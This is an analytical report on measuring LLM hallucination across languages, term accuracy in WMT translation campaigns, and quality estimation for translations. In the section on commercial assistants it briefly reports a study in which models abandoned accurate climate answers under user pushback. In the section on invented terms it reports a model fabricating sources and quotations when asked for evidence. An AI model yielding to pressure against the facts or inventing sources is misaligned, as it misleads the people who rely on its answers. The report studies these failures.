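The 11 models in the study by ul Islam and colleagues each hallucinated between 7% and 12% of their tokens, on average across the languages. The two Gemma models had the lowest rates, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 had the highest. Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more overall than those with 7 to 9 billion. These rates cover all six error types in MFAVA, so they include opinions and unverifiable statements as well as false ones.

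The hallucination rates ranged from 5.83% in Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.81% in Hebrew. Across all 30 languages, the researchers found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its number of Wikipedia articles or its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

However, much of the gap between Sindhi and Hebrew comes from the correction. The table below shows the share of tokens the detector must have flagged, calculated from the published rates. These shares are approximate because the published figures are averages over several runs.

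| | Precision | Recall | Precision / recall | Published rate | Implied flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sindhi | 82.0% | 69.4% | 1.18 | 5.83% | 4.9% |
| Hebrew | 82.8% | 33.0% | 2.51 | 16.81% | 6.7% |

The detector flagged only about a third more in Hebrew than in Sindhi, but Hebrew's published rate is nearly three times Sindhi's. This is because the detector found 33% of the hallucinated Hebrew tokens in the test set, so the formula multiplies the count by 2.5. No other language listed has a multiplier above 1.6. The large correction may be right, since the detector misses two thirds of the errors. But if its recall on the models' real Hebrew answers were 65%, the rate would be an unremarkable 8.5%.

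The Sindhi figure is fragile for a different reason. If a fifth of the tokens in both test sets were hallucinated, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put Sindhi at 1.7% and Hebrew at 15.9%. The Sindhi estimate would be so low because most of the tokens flagged in that language would be false alarms. Hebrew would barely change because false alarms would make up only a small share of its flagged tokens. A better correction might therefore widen the gap between the two languages.

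For 25 of the 30 languages, precision and recall were measured only on errors that GPT-4 inserted and tagged itself. In the five languages that also had human labels, Ul Islam and colleagues estimated the hallucination rates of three models twice, once using GPT-4's tags and once using the human labels. The two sets of 15 estimates had a correlation of 0.83, which they took as support for relying on GPT-4's tags in the other 25 languages.

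That is reassuring about the overall pattern, but less so about comparisons between two languages. Switching from GPT-4's tags to human labels lowers the German rates by about 25% and raises the Arabic ones by about 11%, so an Arabic rate rises by nearly half relative to a German one even though the models' answers are the same. Shifts of this size could easily hide a modest correlation with resource level, and nobody can check for them in the 25 languages that lack human labels.

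The study's most surprising claim is that models supporting more languages hallucinate more. The correlation between a model's declared number of languages and its hallucination rate was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.049. Those numbers imply only five data points (six would give a p-value of about 0.02), so the claim rests on a handful of model families. The families range from Gemma, which officially supports only English, to EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages. These two also come from different developers and differ in much else, including their training data. Another analysis found that the gap between small and large models widened as the number of supported languages rose, but it relied on the same families. The claim is worth testing on more models, but the evidence is too weak to justify rejecting a multilingual model.

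### Higher rates in Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the pattern most people would expect. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. It therefore measures faithfulness errors, whereas ul Islam and colleagues set out to measure factual correctness.

Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to include wrong facts, dates or numbers, most of them subtle. They then trained a separate small classifier to detect such errors in each of 30 European languages, and used four of the classifiers to score five open models on 1,000 questions per language. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of tokens the classifier flagged, and the second is the share of answers with at least one flagged token.

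| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Cogito-Qwen-32B | Cogito-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% / 7% | 1% / 2% | 2% / 3% | 1% / 1% | 2% / 3% |
| German | 9% / 17% | 3% / 4% | 5% / 6% | 5% / 6% | 5% / 6% |
| Danish | 17% / 52% | 8% / 12% | 8% / 13% | 7% / 9% | 7% / 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% / 60% | 17% / 26% | 20% / 27% | 18% / 18% | 15% / 19% |

Every model has its highest rates in Icelandic and its lowest in English. But these rates are not corrected for the classifiers' errors, and Thoresen and Smart acknowledge that false positives may inflate them, particularly in lower-resource languages.

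Test scores are reported only for Danish and German, but they are enough to cause concern. The Danish classifier mislabelled about 10% of the tokens in its test set, more than the 7% to 8% it flagged in the four larger models' answers. The test set included many deliberately altered answers, so the classifier may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary text.

The table limits how much of the Icelandic result false alarms can explain. The classifier flagged 15% of the tokens in Cogito-Llama-70B's Icelandic answers, so its false alarm rate there is at most 15%, assuming it flags hallucinated tokens at least as often as correct ones. If the same limit holds for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, where it flagged 36%, then at least about 25% of that model's Icelandic tokens are hallucinated, since (36 − 15) / (100 − 15) ≈ 25%. The classifier flagged only 3% of the model's English tokens, so it would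 have to miss almost nine in ten hallucinated English tokens for the two rates to be equal. Qwen3-0.6B therefore almost certainly hallucinates more in Icelandic than in English.

The case for the larger models is weaker. With a recall of 85% and a false alarm rate of 14%, the classifier would flag 15% of Cogito-Llama-70B's Icelandic tokens, as it did, even if only 2% were hallucinated, the same share as it flagged in English. There is no particular reason to think the false alarm rate is that high, but having people label a few hundred Icelandic answers would show whether it is, and would cost far less than labelling all 30 languages.

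### Why the studies disagree

Counting hallucinations by answer rather than by sentence or token can change which language looks worse. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in the languages they handle best, so those answers contain more hallucinated tokens even when the rate per token is the same. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. An answer of two sentences then has a 19% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer of eight sentences has a 57% chance. A study that counts answers with errors would find about three times as many in the language with the longer answers, though each sentence is equally reliable in both. The rate per sentence is usually better for comparing models across languages, but the rate per answer may matter more to a user who reads the whole answer.

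Thoresen and Smart suggest that counting hallucinations by token inflates the rate in low-resource languages, because tokenizers split their words into many pieces. This would happen if names split more than common words, as they may well do. If every word split equally, the rate would stay the same because the total number of tokens would grow in proportion. Suppose a 20-word answer contains one wrong name. At one token per word, the rate is 5%. If the name becomes six tokens and the other 19 words average 1.5 each, the same mistake gives a rate of 17%. Counting factual claims instead of tokens would avoid this, but someone then has to divide the answers into claims consistently in every language.

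Refusals also affect the measured rate. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions in English and gets 10 wrong, but answers only 50 of 100 in Yoruba and gets 8 wrong. Its hallucination rate is lower in Yoruba if the count covers all questions (8% against 10%) but higher if it covers only those answered (16% against 10.5%). The older benchmark NoMIRACL showed a similar effect on questions that the supplied passages did not answer, where the model should decline. Models that often declined to answer hallucinated less in Swahili and Yoruba, although one would expect weak performance in those languages. Such a low rate may only mean that the model seldom answers. In the 30-language study, a manual check of 60 answers by Aya-23-8B in German and Arabic found that 5% were "I don't know" responses. These lower the measured rate because they add tokens to the total but no hallucinations. The check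 covered only one model in two high-resource languages, so it does not show how common refusals were in Sindhi.

The studies also used different kinds of questions. The 30-language study drew its questions from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi and Hebrew questions covered different topics. It had 1,029 questions in Sindhi, 1,991 in Hebrew and 367 in Hindi, partly because few articles in smaller Wikipedias were long enough and free of warnings about missing references. The Sindhi articles that passed may be mostly about subjects that Sindhi editors care about and that Sindhi text covers relatively well. Datta and colleagues instead asked models the same questions in translation and found large drops in accuracy in low-resource languages. The better design for a service is the one whose questions are closer to what its users ask. A Sindhi speaker, for example, may never ask for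 the seat of a county in Texas, but may well ask about foreign medicines or visa rules.

GPT-4 wrote the Sindhi questions too. The researchers checked by hand whether the articles contained the answers, but only for questions in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The articles contained the answers to 98% of the questions checked. If GPT-4's Sindhi questions were simpler or vaguer than its German ones, they would have been easier to answer without error.

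Model size does not seem to explain the disagreement. In MultiWikiQHalluA, the gap between Icelandic and English was 33 percentage points for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 13 points for the one with 70 billion, so a lack of data affects small models more. All 11 models in the 30-language study had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so their size should have led to a clear disadvantage for low-resource languages, but the study found none.

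The different tasks and the detectors' errors therefore seem more likely explanations. A model answering from an Icelandic passage is given the answer, so its hallucination rate depends mainly on how well it reads and writes Icelandic. A model answering from memory may know little about the subject in any language, which could obscure the differences between languages. To account for detector errors, one study applied a correction that can more than double a language's estimated rate, while the other applied none. Neither result justifies assuming a rate for an untested language. A team with a limited labelling budget would still do well to start with its low-resource languages, because the detector's errors are least known there.

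All these rates describe a model's first answer to a question. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. Such a rate may be too low for a chat service in every language, and a team could check by including some longer conversations in its sample.

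### Commercial assistants in 14 languages

The models in these studies are much smaller than the ones behind the main commercial assistants. The broadest comparison of those assistants by human reviewers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

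They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link to an article that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, the category closest to hallucination, affected 20%, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three, mainly because of its sourcing. The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier round by the BBC alone.

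AI assistants misrepresented news content in every language studied, but not equally often. The press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), states that this happens 45% of the time "regardless of language or territory". However, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40% across 23 sets of results, one for each combination of broadcaster and language. Each set has only about 120 answers. If the true rate were 20% everywhere, chance alone would put most sets between 13% and 27%, so the differences are too large to be only sampling noise.

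Language is only one possible cause of these differences. The EBU and BBC say they did not design the study to compare languages, and they list other factors that could matter, such as how much of a broadcaster's reporting is available online, how its website is set up, and how strictly its journalists applied the rating scale. Journalists from a single broadcaster rated the answers in most languages, so their strictness is hard to separate from the assistants' performance. The French results might help, since broadcasters in France, Belgium and Canada all rated answers in French. If those three sets of results differ from one another about as much as they differ from the Czech or Finnish results, the overall range is weak evidence about the effect of language.

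The researchers counted answers that contained no web link, a measure that does not depend on anyone's judgement, and found significantly fewer of them in English than across all languages. Missing links slow monitoring, because a reviewer can check a claim much faster with a link to its source. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries even though the prompt asked for GPB's own site.

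These figures are now a year and a half old, and the companies have since replaced the models behind the assistants. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still cites the October 2025 results.

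The EBU and BBC also called on AI developers to regularly publish their own results by language and market. A company buying access to a model can ask its supplier for the same results. It should also ask how many answers people labelled in each language, and what the recall and false alarm rate are for any detector used to produce the figures.

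## Checking specialised terms in each language

A team needs labels in each language to estimate hallucination rates, but it can check terminology with only a list of approved terms and a program that finds them in a translation. The procedure is the same for every language, but the program recognises correct terms much more easily in some languages than in others, and missing them makes a good translation look bad.

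### How the check works

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs competitions between translation systems, including rounds on terminology in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The organisers give each system a text and a list of source terms with the required translation of each. A program then finds the listed terms in the source text and looks for their required translations in the system's output. *Term accuracy* is the share of required translations that the program finds.

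A short English–Polish sample about engines, published by WMT (2026), shows how automatic term checks can go wrong. The term list translates "camshaft" as *wał rozrządu* and "cam" as *krzywka*. The source has "camshaft" three times and "cam" once. A program that ignores word boundaries would also find "cam" inside every "camshaft". Polish nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the translation has *wału rozrządu* twice, *wale rozrządu* once and *krzywce* once. All four are correct, but exact matching gives an accuracy of 0% because none is spelled as it is in the list.

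A *lemmatiser*, a program that reduces each word to its dictionary form, raises the accuracy to 100%. It has to process the list as well as the translation, because *rozrządu* is an inflected form of *rozrząd*. It also has to pick the right dictionary form, since *wale* can be a form of *wał* (a shaft) or the plural of *wal* (a whale).

In most texts, some terms appear in their dictionary form, so the gap between exact and lemmatised matching is smaller. Suppose a document has 10 required terms. Six match exactly, two more match only after lemmatising, and the translator got the other two wrong. Measured accuracy is 60% with exact matching and 80% with a lemmatiser. Exact matching flags four terms as errors, but two of them are correct, so its precision is 50%, compared with 100% with a lemmatiser. If a team has a lemmatiser for German but not for Urdu, Urdu will seem to have the worse translator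 even if the two translations are equally good.

Lemmatising has the opposite weakness. It accepts a term with any ending, so *Geometria wał rozrządu* ("the geometry of the camshaft" with the wrong case) would pass. WMT therefore added a measure for the 2026 round of how well the terms fit their sentences grammatically.

Even with a lemmatiser, a program will not find every term. Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, studied English research papers and talks about language processing and their French translations. Exact matching accounted for only 62% to 63% of the term occurrences that their software found, and lemmatising raised this to 82% to 87%. Most of the rest were near-synonyms or shortened forms, such as "translation system" for "automatic translation system". A simple check would skip these occurrences without counting them as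 right or wrong, so its accuracy score would not reflect how many it left out.

The other standard measure is *consistency*, which is how far a translation uses the same term each time for a given source term. A German manual that always uses *Verzeichnis* for "folder", when the client wants *Ordner*, has an accuracy of 0% and a consistency of 100%. WMT compares all the translations of a source term with the most common one in the text. Other researchers compare later translations with the first one, or each translation with the one before it. The table applies all three methods to a manual with four uses of *Ordner* and one of *Verzeichnis*.

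| Order of the five uses | Uses that match the most common term | Later uses that match the first | Neighbouring uses that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordner, Verzeichnis, Ordner, Ordner, Ordner | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Verzeichnis, Ordner, Ordner, Ordner, Ordner | 80% | 0% | 75% |

The choice of measure can also change which translator looks best. Dahan and colleagues compared the French versions of 32 research papers, mostly by human translators, with translations by four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, EuroLLM-9B and EuroLLM-22B. The human versions ranked first of the five on a measure that also required the listed term, but last on agreement between neighbouring uses of a term. The gaps were only a few points, but a team comparing languages should still use the same measure for all of them.

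### German, Spanish and Russian in 2025

The main track of the 2025 campaign covered translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian, with 1,589 required terms in total. Each system translated the texts three times: with no list, with the proper list, and with a list of ordinary words drawn at random from the texts. The random list serves as a control, because any list gives the system extra material to work from. If the proper list helps more, the extra benefit must come from the terms themselves.

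Semenov and colleagues, who organised the campaign, report that the best system scored about 99% in all three languages with the proper list and about 45% to 52% with random words. It would therefore have chosen about half of the required terms without the proper list, which accounted for the rest. The top-ranked entry was called o3-term-guide, apparently after OpenAI's o3 model.

In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) found a similar share in different material. They had SalamandraTA, an open translation model with 7 billion parameters, translate medical examples without showing it the list. In 47.5% of them, it still produced every listed term. Terms that a model gets right without the list make accuracy hard to interpret. If half the terms in a test are this easy, a system that ignores the list still scores 50%, and one that scores 79% has got only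 58% of the hard terms right. A team can avoid the problem by first running its model without the list, then separately reporting its accuracy with the list on the terms it missed.

Weaker systems' scores in the 2025 campaign varied widely between languages. One scored 79.0% in German and only 34.6% in Russian. Most of that gap probably comes from the translations rather than the matching tool. Although Russian has more case endings than German, the same tool gave the best system about 99% in Russian, so it can evidently recognise correct Russian terms. However, a system that pasted every term in its dictionary form would also score well, even though the resulting Russian would be bad.

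Scores can also differ by translation direction within the same language pair. In a track with long finance documents, one system scored 96.6% when translating from English into Chinese but 62.4% from Chinese into English. A lack of English data is unlikely to explain the gap. One possible explanation is that Chinese nouns do not inflect, which makes matching easier. Another is that English often has several names for the same thing in finance, such as "shareholders' equity" and "stockholders' equity", and a list may contain only one of them. The two scores are not enough to confirm either explanation.

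All these languages are well resourced. English, German, Spanish and Chinese are in the richest class on the scale by Joshi and colleagues, and Russian is in the class below. The 44-point gap between German and Russian is therefore reason for concern about languages with much less data, but it can't be used to predict their scores.

A model seems able to learn to follow a term list in a language for which it has no term examples. Liao and Melero trained SalamandraTA several times on the same amount of term data, changing only the share of hard examples, in which the model's own translation had contradicted the list. On the 2025 test, average accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. Russian gained the most, at 15.7 points, although none of the term data was in Russian. The model's general translation training had included Russian, and it seems to have learned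 from the other languages to consult the list when its own first choice differs.

### Polish and Basque in 2026

The October 2026 campaign was the first to include what WMT calls lower-resourced languages with rich morphology, meaning that their words take many forms. Systems translated engineering and medical documents from English into Polish, and engineering documents from Spanish into Basque. Each document was about 2,000 words long. The term list covered the whole collection, so each system had to identify which terms applied to each document.

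The table shows Liao and Melero's figures for term accuracy after lemmatising. It covers the human reference translation and the eight systems, out of 22, with the highest averages.

| | Polish | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| COZY-flash | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| COZY | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Agentic-Sonnet | 95.2% | 94.3% |
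| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% |

A score of 95% for specialised terms is better than the human translation's score in Polish but clearly worse in Basque. The eight systems average about the same in both languages, 94.6% in Polish and 95.0% in Basque. However, five of them scored above the human translation in Polish, while none did in Basque, where the best was 2.7 points below it.

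The Polish systems did not necessarily translate terms better than the human did. Liao and Melero point out that the lists often give one target term for several source terms. "Boot lid" and "trunk lid", the British and American names for the same part, both become *klapa bagażnika*. If the source mentions "both the boot lid and the trunk lid", a translation that follows the list must read *zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika*, or "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A sensible translator would change this and lose a point. Such cases may explain part of the human translation's 6.4% shortfall in Polish. General quality scores can have the opposite effect, and one that Liao and Melero used to guide corrections gave a higher score to a version that varied the wording.

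The systems' ranking also depends on the language. TaT scored highest of the eight in Polish and lowest in Basque, so a company that relied on the Polish results would choose badly for Basque. The differences between the other systems are mostly small, and the table leaves out the 14 systems with lower averages. Their scores may vary more between languages, as those of the weaker systems did in 2025.

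The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings paper with the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". The results of the top eight systems fit this, since all used more than 91% of the listed terms in both languages. Finding the terms was harder in a second track, where systems received no list and had to learn the terms from sample translations. Finding terms can also fail when there is a list. SalamandraTA's developers split each document into chunks of about 500 words and gave the model only the list entries that their program had found in each chunk. If the program did not recognise an inflected form in the Spanish source, the model never received the required Basque term. A monitor that used the same program would miss the same occurrence. Using a different matching program in the monitor is an easy way to reduce this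 risk.

### Icelandic legal and sports terms

A system that translates well in general may still translate specialised terms poorly. Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*, built a test for translation from English into Icelandic. It covers terms in science, technology, economics and society from the agreement, which extends most of the EU's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. An online system translated these terms best, although it had not scored very high for general translation quality in preliminary results. Manual evaluation confirmed that the test can help in choosing a system for documents related to the agreement.

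A language's resource level does not determine whether it has term lists. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people but a long tradition of terminology work. Bengali has hundreds of times as many speakers as Icelandic but may have no approved list for a given field. A team should therefore look for lists from ministries, professional bodies and language institutes before assuming that a small language has none.

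Sports terms are less settled than legal ones because fans and journalists keep coining new ones. *Up to Par?* (2025) tested 34 systems on Icelandic sports language, and all of them had trouble to varying degrees. In *Scoring the Translation*, Steingrímsson and Sigurdsson later revised the automatic scoring and found that it agreed with human evaluation of six systems. They also published a list of terms for sports including basketball, chess, football and golf. Teams should likewise compare an automatic check with human judgement in each language before relying on its scores, even if the same code already works in other languages.

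### When a mismatch is an error

Dahan and colleagues argue that whether using a different term is an error depends on what the term list is for. If a company requires a single term because of a trademark, for safety or to match the buttons on a screen, any other term is an error. But many lists are only guidance on vocabulary, and international standards for terminology distinguish preferred terms from merely acceptable ones. *Verzeichnis* is an error in a manual for software whose menu uses *Ordner*, but may be fine in a magazine article about the same software.

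Professional translators often vary their terms unless told not to. The human translations matched the term list for only 81.5% of terms in the French research papers and 72.3% in the talks. In one sentence, the translator used both *parole rapportée* and *discours rapporté* for "reported speech", and both are valid. In another paper, where "pitch" occurred 14 times, the list gave *tonie*, but the translator used *hauteur* and *mélodique* depending on the context. A monitor that required 90% of terms to match the list would have flagged these human translations as bad.

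All four models in that comparison scored higher than the human translations once the prompt contained the listed terms, with 85% to 89% on the papers and 78% to 87% on the talks. As with Polish, this means the models kept to the list more closely, which may or may not make a better translation.

*TermJudge* (2026), a metric by three of the same researchers, automates part of the decision. It accepts any translation that matches the expected term after lemmatising. For most other translations, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) uses the list entry and the surrounding text to check whether the translation is an error. If the translation is not an error, the model checks whether there is a reason for the variation in the document, such as avoiding repetition or spelling out an acronym at first mention. Variation without a reason counts as an inconsistency. For example, if an author alternates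 between "percutaneous nephrolithotomy", a kidney operation, and its acronym PNL, translating both as *néphrolithotomie percutanée* is medically correct but loses the author's distinction.

The metric also weighs errors by type, deducting four points for leaving a term untranslated, three for inventing a word-for-word translation, and one for using the established term for a neighbouring concept. In a test on biomedical translations by ten systems, its scores matched human judgements more closely than those of ten other metrics. This is good evidence for separating errors from valid variants, but it all comes from translation between English and French. The same steps in Bengali would require a term list, a lemmatiser and a model that can handle specialist writing in that language, and nobody has tested how well the metric works in Bengali.

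If valid variation is common, giving a translation model a strict term list might do harm. Dahan and colleagues measured whether models kept a source variant, for example by translating an acronym as an acronym. With the list in the prompt, models kept the variant less often in six of eight comparisons, but the measure covered fewer than one in ten term occurrences. *TermJudge* later tested eight systems on texts from the same field and judged every occurrence. Adding the list improved term translation in every comparison, by removing real errors rather than valid variants. On this evidence, a team should give its translation model the list but not treat every departure from it as an error.

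The simplest way for a monitor to do this is to give each entry in the term list a status, such as required, preferred, allowed or forbidden. The monitor raises an alarm when a required term is missing, but not when an allowed variant appears. It can count missing preferred terms for someone to review once a month. The statuses need to be set separately for each language, because the difference in meaning between English "folder" and "directory" is not quite the same as between their German counterparts, and a third language may have only one word for both.

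Sometimes the right term is the English one. Spanish-speaking software developers use "pull request" for a proposed change to code. A model might write *solicitud de extracción*, which Liao and Melero describe as understandable but different from what developers read every day. Someone who knows Spanish but not software would probably accept it. The list therefore has to include terms that should stay in English, and someone who works in the field has to choose them.

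### Invented terms

If a language has no term list, a language model can draft one in minutes. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026) tested how reliable such a draft is. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek for the French equivalents of 160 English terms, half from Earth science and half from language processing. A professional translator checked the answers against specialised texts and term banks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and GPT-4o worst, but all four made errors.

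Some of these errors would be hard to catch. For "megathrust earthquake", which happens where one tectonic plate slides under another, a model gave *séisme de mégaséquence* instead of *séisme de méga-chevauchement*. The wrong term is grammatical and looks scientific. For "volatile cycling", the movement of substances such as water through the Earth, a model wrote *recyclage* (recycling). Other errors were more obvious. One answer for "treebank", a collection of sentences with their grammar marked, was an adjectival phrase with no noun.

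The models' stated confidence was slightly higher on average for correct answers, but it often stayed high for wrong ones, especially with the two GPT models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence dropped more when its answers were wrong.

Asking for evidence did not help either. Minder and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give a scientific source for each French term, quote a sentence from that source, and not invent anything. Most of the sources did not exist, at least not in French, and the researchers could not find any of the quoted sentences. The terms also became less accurate, although the researchers caution that a model's performance can vary between runs. Newer models may invent less, and one that searches the web may find real sources. Whoever builds the list should still open each source and search for the term in it, which takes a minute or two.

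French has term banks and large collections of specialised text against which invented terms can be checked. In a language without them, an invented term could end up on the approved list unnoticed. Translations that use it would then pass the check, while those that use the specialists' actual term would be flagged. Measuring consistency would not reveal the error either, because the translations could all use the same invented term. An incomplete list approved by experts is therefore safer than a long one written by a model.

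Models are also unreliable at finding wrong terms without a term list. Minder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o marked errors in students' translations about Earth science and found 185 of the 289 terminology errors, a recall of 64%. At that rate, the model may help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it would miss about one error in three.

In some fields, specialists have not agreed on a term in the language, so there is no standard translation to check against. The list can mark such a term as undecided. The monitor then checks only that each document uses one term throughout, and leaves the entry out of the accuracy score. If two experts prefer different terms, the list can allow both until one becomes established. Counting these cases as errors would lower the scores of languages whose terminology is still developing, even when the translations are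 good.

### What each language needs

The search, the formulas for accuracy and consistency, and the set of statuses can be the same for every language, and the translation model can be run with and without the list in each one. The rest takes separate work in each language, most of it on the list itself. A company with 300 terms and 30 languages has 9,000 decisions to make. If an expert can settle 15 an hour, they take 600 hours, or 20 hours per language. Starting with the 50 terms that would do the most harm if wrong reduces this to about 100 hours.

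One list of terms per language may not be enough. Child custody is *elterliche Sorge* in German law but *Obsorge* in Austrian law, so a list made for German courts would flag correct Austrian translations as errors. The October 2026 conference included a test of legal terms in different varieties of German, according to Machine Translate's programme listing.

The tools for handling word forms also differ by language. Where there is no lemmatiser, experts can add the inflected forms to the list by hand. This is manageable for 50 terms, even in Polish, where a noun has seven cases in the singular and seven in the plural, giving at most 14 forms, many of them identical. Matching only the first few letters of each word is quicker but riskier, because it would accept *wałek rozrządu*, another common Polish name for a camshaft, even if the client had forbidden it.

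Before using the check on a model, a team should run it on human translations that the client has approved, as WMT did with its reference texts. If approved Urdu translations score only 60%, the list or the matching is faulty, and a low score for the model's Urdu is weak evidence of mistakes. A speaker who knows the field can then read 50 of the mismatches and sort them into unrecognised word forms, valid variants and real errors. The team can improve the matching tool to recognise the missed forms and add the valid variants to the list. After these fixes, the score of the approved translations becomes the standard for that language. In the 2026 campaign, that standard would have been about 94% for Polish and 99% for Basque.

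## Using translation quality estimation to catch hallucinated translations

Quality estimation (QE) compares the whole translation with its source, so it can catch errors that a check of listed terms would miss, such as a clause left out of a German contract that uses every approved term. It can run on every translation a model produces. One QE model usually accepts dozens of languages, which makes it an obvious choice for a shared detector. However, it works much better in some languages than in others, and it often misses fluent translations that are only partly wrong.

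### Four ways to check one translation

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is fluent, but it wrongly changes "we" to "I" and "Italian" to "Spanish".

*Models trained on human scores* read the source and the translation and output one number. Developers make them by adjusting a multilingual model until its scores are close to those people gave past translations. CometKiwi, a widely used model from 2022, was trained mostly on scores collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019. The newer MetricX-25, built on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, was trained on scores up to 2023. A model of this kind might give the Italian example 25 out of 100, but that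 number would not show a reviewer what is wrong.

*Sentence embeddings* are lists of numbers that represent meaning. LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, converts each sentence separately, and sentences that mean the same should get similar lists whatever their language. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows of length 1. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the cosine. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and for (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) it is 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. BLASER 2.0, a related tool, adds a small network trained on human ratings of similarity. Embeddings are well suited to spotting a translation about a different subject, but "I don't speak Spanish!" would probably get a fairly high similarity because it is about nearly the same subject as its source.

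A translation model predicts each word from the source text and the words it has already written. ALTI+ estimates how much each contributed, and the source's share is called *source influence*. Low source influence suggests that the output is detached from the source. But the measure might look normal if the model mistranslates *italiano* as "Spanish", because the source still influenced the word. ALTI+ also needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot check a commercial model that returns only text.

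Some teams use the model's confidence instead, adding up the log probabilities it gave to each word. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, warns that a model with strong English can give a high probability to a sentence unrelated to its source.

*Language models that mark error spans* list the wrong words and grade each error as minor or major. Under MQM, a common scoring scheme, a minor error usually subtracts one point and a major error five. If a model marked "I" as minor and "Spanish" as major, the translation would score −6, and a reviewer would know which words to check. Omissions are harder to mark because the translation has no words for the missing text. AIP, an entry in the 2025 campaign, had the model insert an empty tag where that text belonged.

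### HalOmi and partial errors

The HalOmi dataset of 2023 was an early broad test of such methods. Annotators labelled omissions and full and partial hallucinations, at the sentence and word level, in 18 translation directions with different resource levels. Earlier work on German–English had found that embeddings detected hallucinations better than the translation model's internal measures. HalOmi's main finding was that conclusions from a single language pair mostly did not hold across the larger set, so a method chosen for its results on German may not work on Yoruba.

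In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) later used HalOmi to examine two larger QE models, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-XXL. They had Gemini-2.0-Flash estimate each translation's *coverage*, the share of the source's meaning that it kept. Both QE models reliably gave low scores to translations that kept almost nothing and high scores to nearly complete ones. Between 30% and 80% coverage, however, their scores no longer rose steadily with coverage, and they often gave high scores to flawed translations. The medicine leaflet translation that kept "Take with food" but dropped "Do not drive" is the kind that falls in this range, and it still reads as a good sentence.

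This analysis used another model's estimates as its reference, and coverage measures what a translation omits, not what it adds. The analysis is therefore better evidence about omissions than about partial hallucinations. CoDrift, a set of 3,326 test items from the 2025 campaign, tests additions with translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often failed to give these translations lower scores. A language model generated the irrelevant text specifically for the test set, so additions in real translations may be easier or harder to catch.

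Partial errors are common. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, finds omissions or additions in 21.2% of 5,000 real-world translations by the team's previous 30-billion-parameter model. Language models judged the translations, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by combining QE with a second check. A language model sorts each translation into one of four classes, and the class sets a multiplier for the QE score: 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, and 0.1 for no match. A fluent but partial translation with a QE score of 85 would drop to 59.5 or 25.5. They used the adjusted score to train translation models, but a monitor could calculate the same score.

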